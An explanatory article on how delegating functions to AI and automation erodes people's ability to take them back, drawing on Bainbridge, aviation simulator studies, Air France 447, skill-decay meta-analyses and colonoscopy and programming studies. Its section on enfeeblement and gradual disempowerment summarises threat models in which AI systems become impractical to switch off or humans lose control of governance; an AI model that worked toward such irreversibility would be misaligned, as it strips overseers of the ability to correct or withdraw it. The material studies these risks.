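# Loss of human fallback capacity: why functions handed to AI can be hard to take back

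## What it takes to take a function back

A function is a continuing job that somebody has to get done, such as paying staff, flying an aircraft or running an electricity grid. When people hand a function to a machine, they usually stop performing it themselves and may eventually lose the ability. Fallback capacity is whatever would let people perform the function without the machine. Engineers and psychologists have worried about losing this capacity in aviation and process control for decades. Writers on artificial intelligence now share the worry because AI systems can take over work that needs judgment, along with much of the knowledge of how to do it.

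Taking a function back means returning it to people, by choice or because the system failed. A sudden return, when the automation stops or someone switches it off, is called a manual reversion. Taking a function back requires the right to withdraw the delegation, a technical means of stopping the system, and the ability to do the work afterwards. An organization can have the right and the means to stop a system but lack the ability to do its work.

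Suppose a café has paid its twelve staff through an online payroll service for six years. The owner is allowed to cancel with a month's notice and can close the account in a minute, but the staff will still expect their wages on Friday. The bookkeeper who used to work out the tax by hand has retired, and the owner never replaced her. Only the service has a record of how much holiday pay each person has built up and why one waiter's deductions differ from everyone else's. The café will probably find a way to pay them, but a hospital in the same position would have less room to improvise.

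In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the same gap for AI. They write that an organization may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but still find intervention hard because it has no workable alternative. They focus on whether a delegation stays "reversible in practice". They argue that an off switch is enough when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating a worse hazard. Of these conditions, the last depends on fallback capacity.

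### The four parts of fallback capacity

One requirement for taking a function back is people with the skill to perform it. People who stop calculating or flying by hand get worse at it. This is called skill decay, and it happens much faster for some skills than for others. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all because a machine did the work from the start. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees does not yet exist, and it offers its own account as hypotheses to test. It also suggests that never-skilling may be harder to detect than decay, because a test can show that a doctor has become worse, but a trainee who never had the skill has no earlier score for comparison.

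Either kind of loss can be latent, going unnoticed for years because the automation still gets the work done. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which sorted 8,356 risk scenarios involving AI agents in the workplace, found latent loss even where the AI only assists a worker who remains in the job. The deskilling is slow and easy to miss until it is too late to reverse. Because these are scenarios rather than recorded incidents, the finding doesn't show how often this happens.

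The second part is staff and a pipeline to train their successors, because skills are lost when the people who have them leave. Employers lose this capacity through layoffs and retirements and, less noticeably, by not hiring beginners. Beginners learn on simple cases, which are often the first that AI takes over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for handing tasks to AI agents, warns that people could be left with only the edge cases and failures, which would threaten apprenticeship. The pipeline can shrink even before AI takes over the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage makes AI more necessary.

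Taking a function back also requires records, such as manuals, case files and source code. Instructions go out of date when people stop following them and nobody updates them, and records can end up with a supplier in a form that only its software can read. Even good records never fully capture tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by practice. They often also leave out operational state, the current facts needed to continue a job midway, such as open cases, commitments, exceptions and the reasons for them. A firm with excellent manuals and expert staff may still not know what its system promised a customer yesterday. People learn a job's operational state by doing the job, and they begin to lose track of it as soon as they hand the job over.

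Institutions are the fourth part. The people doing the work need a budget, legal authority, procedures and a manager who can make decisions. Organizations tend to abolish these arrangements for sensible reasons once a machine does the job, and rehiring the old staff does not restore them.

### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the thinking about automation and skill goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Her paper is about control rooms in process industries, with some examples from flight decks.

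The designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer has given little thought to supporting. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong.

Taking over a process requires practice at controlling it. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one sends it swinging back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. When the plant responds oddly, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was wrong, and correcting their mistakes adds to their workload.

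Operators who rarely run a plant themselves also become worse at diagnosing its problems. People recall what they use often, and working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching does not replace it. An operator who suddenly has to take over also doesn't know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once has no time for this and has to decide on minimal information.

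Operators usually have to take over from automatic control when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has taken away the practice that would have built that skill. Watching the machine does not replace that practice, and people are bad at it. Even highly motivated observers cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also noted that the automated plants of her day had former manual operators as monitors and were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

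The paper argues from earlier experiments and observation, and it does not measure how fast monitors get worse. It limits its argument to functions that cannot pause, such as keeping an aircraft in the air. Where a process can be shut down simply and cheaply, an automatic shutdown solves the problem, and nobody needs to take over in a hurry.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, software that carries out many steps with little human direction. A person who approves an agent's steps needs critical judgment and knowledge of the task. Long use of such systems weakens both, they argue, and some users may never develop the basic skills. Bainbridge's operator still sat in the control room, but an organization that delegates a whole function to AI may keep no human operator.

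### How a grant of authority stops being reversible

This matters for deciding how much authority to give an AI system, because people tend to accept a risky grant more readily if they believe they can revoke it. The ability to change course is worth something even to those who never use it. Economists call this option value, and a simple case shows how it can shrink. Let *p* be the chance that a delegation turns out badly, *L* the loss if it does and people leave it in place, and *C* the cost of taking the function back, which ends the loss. Then

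option value = *p* × max(*L* − *C*, 0).

Suppose *p* is one in ten and *L* is 100. While taking the function back costs 20, the option to do so is worth 8. Some years later, the experienced staff have left and taking it back costs 90, so the option is worth 1. Once the cost reaches 100, taking the function back is no better for the agency than putting up with the bad outcome. Its right to revoke the grant is then worth nothing, even though the right is unchanged on paper and nobody decided to make the grant permanent.

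A function may pass to AI through many small, ordinary decisions. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a teacher who drafts feedback with a model because the class is too large, and a public office that automates triage because its staff are overwhelmed. Each decision is reasonable, but problems start when nobody asks which abilities people will still practice.

Delegation can also reinforce itself. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which people who delegate get less practice, become slower or worse at working independently, and so find further delegation more attractive. The immediate benefit of checking the AI also falls as the system becomes more reliable, because there are fewer errors to catch. The paper holds that an ability is most worth preserving when it is hard to reacquire, hard to substitute, or especially useful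 in situations such as AI failure. In one of its worked cases, two histories of learning leave people with the same unaided accuracy, 68 percent, but with different coverage of the cases that the AI gets wrong. An organization that tracked only average accuracy could not tell which of these two fallbacks it had.

How far the loop runs is uncertain. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), dependence becomes nearly irreversible once AI capability passes a threshold, while calculator-level tools stay in a safe region. But the simulation's equations assume that relearning requires some remaining skill.

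### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

Writers on catastrophic AI risk have extended this concern from organizations to whole societies, mostly under the name enfeeblement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used the term for people becoming physically or mentally weaker through AI assistance. It raised the concern that individuals and institutions with impaired judgment would mismanage hazardous technologies they had inherited. It called for agreed measures of abilities such as numeracy and working memory so that people would notice a decline.

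Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, focus on know-how, which they argue erodes as people delegate more and more important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself. They add that displaced people may find it hard to re-enter an industry once AI has automated parts of it. Hendrycks and others develop the idea in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), describing a gradual slide into dependence driven by convenience and competition. If AI systems come to run power grids, people may not even want an easy way to deactivate them, since an easy off switch would itself put the grid's reliability at risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, stress that each delegation can be rational on its own, yet reversal may become practically impossible even after the risks are clear.

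Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human labor, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces these, the dependence weakens, and those who hold back are at a competitive disadvantage. Humans might remain sovereign in name while AI systems write and implement most of the law. This argument is mainly about leverage, and lost skill is only part of it, since a population could stay fully competent and still lose influence because nobody needed its work. But lost skill does reduce leverage, because a government that cannot run its services without AI cannot credibly threaten to take back the functions it has delegated, which leaves it much less to bargain with.

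These works argue mostly from incentives, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they leave out how societies respond. He objects that in scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the drift. Bainbridge knew of a small case of such resistance, at an automated plant where management had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. But those operators could presumably still run the plant by hand, and resistance can achieve much less once people have lost the skills.

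### The case for letting skills go

Losing a skill to technology usually does little harm. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* says that gunpowder displaced archers and the printing press displaced scribes, but that each advance brought progress. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) makes the same point about doctors, who may stop learning skills that technology has made redundant. The lack of these skills will presumably matter less as AI grows more reliable, although the paper asks how doctors would cope in the rare cases when the power or the system fails. People already depend on pilots, farmers and engineers whose work they could not do themselves, and are far better off for it.

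The evidence of harm is also thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) observes that a person working with AI is often more capable than one without it. It lists limited support for the claim that people get worse when the AI is taken away: one contested observational study from medicine, a template from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It contrasts these with a large body of contrary results from earlier technologies.

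Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that every skill AI replaces needs saving. Nobody keeps scribes in reserve in case a printing press breaks, because there are other presses and most printing can wait. By the same reasoning, an organization could drop its human fallback for any function that can pause or that a second AI system could take over.

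The second condition is less dependable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that heavy reliance on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure. If the backup shares a model with the system it backs up, both may fail together. A second AI is also of little use to people who want the function back because they no longer trust AI systems in general. For functions that cannot pause, the remaining option is human fallback capacity, and whether that is worth maintaining depends on the function.

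## Airline pilots and flying by hand

An airliner cannot stop in flight to wait for help, so its human fallback has to be on board. On a modern jet, the autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer works out the route and follows it. The pilots program these systems, watch them, and take over by hand if they fail.

Some of the skills a pilot needs to take over from automation last much longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) traces this finding to a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental arithmetic and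 picturing where the aircraft was. American rules follow the same pattern. A pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly by visual rules without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

Airline pilots seldom go months without flying, but their skills may still fade because they let automation do the part of the job that would keep them in practice.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

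To test this, Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines in a simulator at a NASA research center. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, but most had never flown to Memphis, the airport in the scenarios. A copilot who was working with the researchers did whatever the pilots delegated but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

The pilots flew with three levels of automation. With full automation, the autopilot and autothrottle followed the programmed route. At the middle level, the pilots steered by hand using a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, while the autothrottle set the power. At the lowest level, which pilots call raw data, they steered and set the power themselves using only the basic instruments. The researchers tested full automation only on the arrival. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than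 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or off the scale of the course indicator.

| Share of assignments with an error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: sideways path | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | – | 0% | 13% |
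| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

Most of these rates are low. On the arrival and the approach, neither the level of automation nor recent practice made a statistically significant difference. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with everything switched off, so the skill had survived with very little use. The exception is speed control on a missed approach, when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away with many tasks to do at once. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions here, but its table, reprinted in Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015), lists the 38 percent under raw data.) Casner and colleagues describe these skills as largely intact but a little rusty, which seems fair for the calmer phases of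 flight but somewhat generous for the missed approach.

The pilots did worse without the flight management computer and its map. They had to navigate by VOR, a system of radio beacons that pilots tune in along the route. All of them had learned this in training, but none still practiced it. Fifteen of the 16 still knew how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of the flight. Four pilots read a descent off the chart and said it aloud, but then failed to carry it out. Seven got the missed approach point wrong, six flew the wrong heading after it, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

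The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and gave each pilot three faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but fewer compared the suspect instrument with the others. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude. In the hardest case, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Fifteen pilots slowed down until they set off the stick shaker, which rattles the controls when the wing is close to stalling, or losing lift. Fifteen also eventually diagnosed the fault, but half of the 16 set off the stick shaker between 4 and 13 times.

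About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow the flight during the time that automation frees up. But the study tested 16 people on one occasion, and the correlations may also arise because inattentive pilots simply make more mistakes.

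Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon, so the researchers inferred the loss from what the pilots had once learned. Skill decay is the likely explanation, because the 1971 experiment tested people before and after a gap and found the same split. Later pilots may do worse. All 16 pilots in the study had learned to fly by hand thoroughly, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if training emphasizes it less. Bainbridge had the same concern about operators who had never run a plant manually.

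### Air France 447

The false-airspeed test resembled a real emergency. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, the pilots took over from the autopilot and flew by hand for four minutes and 23 seconds.

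The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

The copilots now had to fly an aircraft that was in steady cruise but close to the upper limit of where it could fly. They got no message that the speed readings disagreed, and neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which is based on controlling pitch and thrust. The original fault lasted about a minute on the display it affected longest.

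In that minute the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him to descend, but then went back to looking for the fault. The aircraft stalled, and neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and did not understand why. He did not recognize the stall either. The crew never pushed the nose firmly down, which they had to do to recover. By then the warning had become misleading. It cut out when the measured speed fell too low, so lowering the nose could set it off again and raising the nose could silence it.

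Skill decay explains only part of this. The copilots had received no in-flight training at high altitude in either hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure, so they had never properly acquired these skills. They had learned the principles of stall recovery in the first hours of basic training. The BEA notes that a pilot is unlikely to meet an approaching stall more than a few times in a career after that, and that the industry's safety model still relies on the skill lasting. Decay is most plausible for stall recovery, but without an earlier measurement of the copilots' skill, nobody can say how much they had lost.

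The cockpit displays and the crew's surprise also contributed. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and at times indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the main stall warning. Training had also taught the pilots to associate buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, with flying too fast, though on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The pilot at the controls may have believed he was flying too fast, which would explain some of his actions.

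Crews on earlier flights had coped better when ice disrupted their airspeed readings. They often failed to apply the procedure too, but they did not stray far from their flight path. In the simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots that Casner and colleagues tested lowered the nose when the stick shaker first activated, although they were flying near an airport and knew it was a test. So the fault alone doesn't normally overwhelm a crew. The poor handling in the first minute seems to have turned a brief fault into a stall, which the alarms and confusion then made very hard to understand. Better hand flying would probably have prevented the crash, but the crew had largely never been taught the skill they lacked.

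Other Air France crews may have had the same weakness. The BEA cites an internal Air France safety review that found that some long-haul and newly trained pilots flew poorly, and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. The mention of newly trained pilots suggests that here too, some pilots had never learned the skills well, in addition to any who had lost them.

### How fast skills fade

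Studies of pilots are small, but psychologists have pooled experiments from many fields to estimate how fast skills fade. They usually measure the loss in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Someone in the middle of a group who loses 1 SD drops to about the 16th percentile of the group's original scores.

The best-known review, which Winfred Arthur and others published in 1998, used 189 data points from 53 articles. According to Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the review found almost no loss (0.01 SD) within a day of training and a loss of 1.4 SD after more than a year. Only three of the data points came from gaps of more than a year. Tatel's table of the 1998 results shows a loss of about 1 SD after a week or less, 0.65 SD after one to three months, and about 1 SD again after six months to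 a year. The smaller loss at one to three months probably reflects differences between the studies, which tested different tasks at different intervals, rather than a recovery of skill.

Tatel then did a much larger analysis, limited to skills that involve physical movement, such as CPR or typing. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 measured effects from 457 reports. The table combines the paper's headline rates with the training gains and projected total losses from the dissertation. "Mixed" measures combine speed and accuracy.

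| Measure of performance | Gain from training | Loss per month | Half the gain gone | All the gain gone, if the line is straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 SD | 0.08 SD | 6.5 months | about 15 months |
| Speed | 1.89 SD | 0.06 SD | 13 months | about 27 months |
| Mixed | 2.47 SD | 0.06 SD | 11 months | about 30 months |

The accuracy figures seem not to add up. Losing 0.08 SD a month for 6.5 months comes to 0.52 SD. If that is half the gain, the whole gain is 1.04 SD and would disappear in 13 months. But the measured gain is 1.49 SD. The explanation is that the fitted line does not start at zero. It starts with a loss of 0.25 SD, so that after *t* months

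loss = 0.25 + 0.08*t*.

This reaches half of 1.49 after a little over six months, and all of it after about 15.

Neither 13 nor 15 months is a safe forecast. If the line continued for two years, people would lose about 2.1 SD after gaining only 1.5, leaving them worse than before they trained, so forgetting must level off at some point. Tatel also tried curves, and some fitted the accuracy data better, but they implied that skill sometimes improves with longer disuse, so Tatel kept the straight line. There is also little evidence about long gaps. Only 14 of the 493 gaps between training and testing were longer than a year, and 44 percent were shorter than a week. Gap length explains only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy loss.

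Much of the rest probably depends on the task. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell faster on laboratory tasks than on real ones, and people tended to retain more complex tasks better than simple ones. Performing a skill even occasionally slowed the loss of accuracy. This suggests that the average rate may be too pessimistic for an experienced pilot. However, many studies tested people over several attempts, during which they may have relearned some of the skill. In more than a quarter of the results, people performed better after the gap, a sign that some of these tests did not measure only forgetting.

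The review's restriction to physical skills matters more for pilots. In the simulator, pilots mostly kept their physical skills, but keeping track of position and diagnosing faults are largely mental skills, which may fade faster than the review's rates suggest. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis with physical skills only, accuracy fell by 0.13 SD within a week, compared with about 1 SD in the original, which had included purely mental tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables. The comparison is only weak evidence about pilots, because such tasks are a poor proxy for working out why an airspeed reading is false.

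An employer also can't tell from an average loss how many people can still do the job. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

### Relearning and what it costs

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Early psychologists showed this by experimenting on themselves, as Tatel recounts. One practiced typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Another returned to the typewriter 25 years after learning to use it, and again after 50 years, when he or she was over 80. In these studies, people were rusty at first but needed less practice to regain their old level than they had needed to reach it. The experiments involved very few people and simple tasks, so they can't show how long a pilot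 would need to relearn flying by hand.

In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007), 192 paid participants trained for about 17 hours on a more demanding task, a simulation of naval warfare, and returned after eight weeks. People who had spread out their practice retained more than people who had crammed. Some participants watched videos of good and bad performances during the break, which helped them adapt the skill to new situations. When watching was optional, those who chose to watch differed from the others in motivation, not ability. If an airline leaves hand flying to each pilot's choice, the most motivated pilots may likewise get most of the practice.

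The cost of keeping a skill depends on how often people need a refresher. Suppose that each refresher restores the full training gain and that accuracy then falls along the fitted line. With a refresher every six months, a pilot would lose about half the gain by the end of each cycle. A refresher every three months would cost twice as much, and the pilot would still lose about a third of the gain because the line starts with an immediate drop. Repeated training may well slow the decline, so pilots could lose less than this. But keeping people close to their best through refresher courses alone is expensive, and a little regular practice in ordinary work may be cheaper.

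Faster relearning helps most when people can choose when to take a function back. An airline that wanted its pilots to navigate by beacon again could retrain them before changing anything. Faster relearning helps much less in a manual reversion. Tatel compares a cyclist who wobbles briefly after years away, usually without harm, with a person giving CPR, whose first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. The Air France copilots left the aircraft's safe range of flight in less than a minute, so being able to relearn stall recovery in an afternoon would not have helped them.

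### Rules on practice

Rules about recent experience do little to keep pilots' hand-flying skills from fading. A pilot who stops flying will exceed a limit of six months without instrument flying, but an airline pilot can stay within it by flying every week while hardly touching the controls. Recurrent training, the regular courses and checks that airline pilots go through, therefore has to maintain those skills.

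The copilots of Air France 447 had received the training the rules required. After the accident, the BEA recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency require regular exercises in hand flying, covering the approach to a stall and recovery from it, including at high altitude. It also wanted pilots to practice in the control modes that an aircraft falls back to when its protections fail. The investigators asked European and American regulators to consider requiring an instrument that shows the wing's angle to the oncoming air, which would have helped the crew recognize the stall.

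More training of this kind helps only if it carries over to failures that pilots have not rehearsed, and Casner and colleagues found some reason to doubt that it does. Seven of their 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven handled the three faults no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may practice only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but its results do not support the idea that practice with any kind of fault is enough.

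Regulators may also struggle to tell whether training has worked. The BEA found that no method existed for checking whether a training program was adequate. French inspectors observed about one Air France flight in 4,000, and before the accident they had made no specific comments to the airline about weaknesses in its crews. Crews know what an inspector wants to see, and an uneventful flight with the automation working gives them little chance to show how they would manage without it.

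Casner and colleagues recommend more practice flying on raw data, without the flight director. Many pilots already steer by hand while following the flight director, but the researchers think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. For the mental skills, they suggest more frequent practice, perhaps on computer-based simulators, or having pilots monitor the automation more closely. Closer monitoring would take no extra flying time, but they question whether people can stay focused on a system that rarely fails. Their experiment did not test any of these remedies. An airline could test one by giving its crews unannounced faults in the simulator before and after changing their training, using different faults the second time.

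## Doctors and programmers working without AI again

Studies of AI tools can avoid a weakness of the pilot study, which had no earlier scores and no comparison group. In some studies, researchers measured people's unaided work before the tools arrived, and in others they gave AI to one group but not to another.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines what such studies should try to measure. Take how well people perform without AI after a period of using it, and subtract how well the same people would have performed at that point if they had never used it:

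*λ* = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance without ever using AI.

A negative *λ* means AI has made people worse at working alone than they would have been without it, and a positive one means they have learned something from it. Nobody can observe both quantities in one person, so a study needs either a similar group without AI or good reason to think nothing else changed. The measure also does not distinguish skill decay from never-skilling. A trainee can improve every month and still have a negative *λ* if they would have improved faster without AI.

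### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in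 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4 percent) in the three months after. The true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Forgetting is an unlikely cause of a one-fifth drop in detection rate over three months. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and they were still practicing without AI, which was off for almost half of the examinations in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less attentive when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. If inattention was the problem, doctors could probably recover much faster than they could relearn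 a forgotten skill.

The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, and other things changed at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers filled the free slots from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The fall was also largest at the two centers that started with the highest detection rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly due to luck.

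The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent when they worked without it in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues think the AI looked helpful in the second period partly because unaided performance had dropped. But a change in patients would also lower detection both with and without AI, and the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent is small enough to be chance.

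It is also unclear whether patients were worse off. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, advanced adenomas are rare, and the study could have missed a fall of nearly half in their detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), urged caution about blaming AI alone. The debate still relies heavily on this study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

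### A Norwegian test of recovery

The Polish study ended while the doctors were still using AI, so it could not show whether they would recover without it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Six of the Norwegian doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimeters.

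| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower, with a margin of error from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31 percent. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

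Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. This fits the idea that attention was the problem. But they did not test their own doctors without AI during the middle phase, so nobody knows whether the doctors' unaided performance had dropped. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to become dependent on it.

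Any loss of skill is harder to detect among the less experienced doctors. On average, their examinations in the last phase came about 17 months after those in the first. They may have improved through ordinary practice in that time, which would hide any loss caused by the AI. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The Norwegian study also didn't count the smallest polyps, so it would have missed a decline limited to those.

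A better trial would test the same doctors without AI before, during and after a period of using it, and compare them with doctors who never had it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI in a random order.

### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people who were still learning, unlike the doctors, who already knew how to do their job before AI arrived. The 52 programmers in the study had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and a randomly chosen half had access to a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

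The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The AI did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The programmers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them themselves, which was probably useful practice.

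Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
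| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The programmers who delegated everything to the AI finished fastest, but they saved only a few minutes. Those who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI. These groups are tiny, and the top score is an average of two people. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

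Everyone was new to the library, so the low scores reflect learning that never happened, an example of never-skilling on a very small scale. People with seven or more years of programming experience also scored lower with AI. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which do the work without asking the programmer to think through a series of questions.

The researchers had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. An employer that asks staff to practice unaided may have the same problem.

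*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment that quizzed 55 students right after they completed programming tasks and again two days later. Students who used AI scored 89 percent on the tasks, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't. On the first quiz about the material, the students who had used AI scored 41 percent and the others 53 percent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 percent, so the students who had used AI had not caught up.

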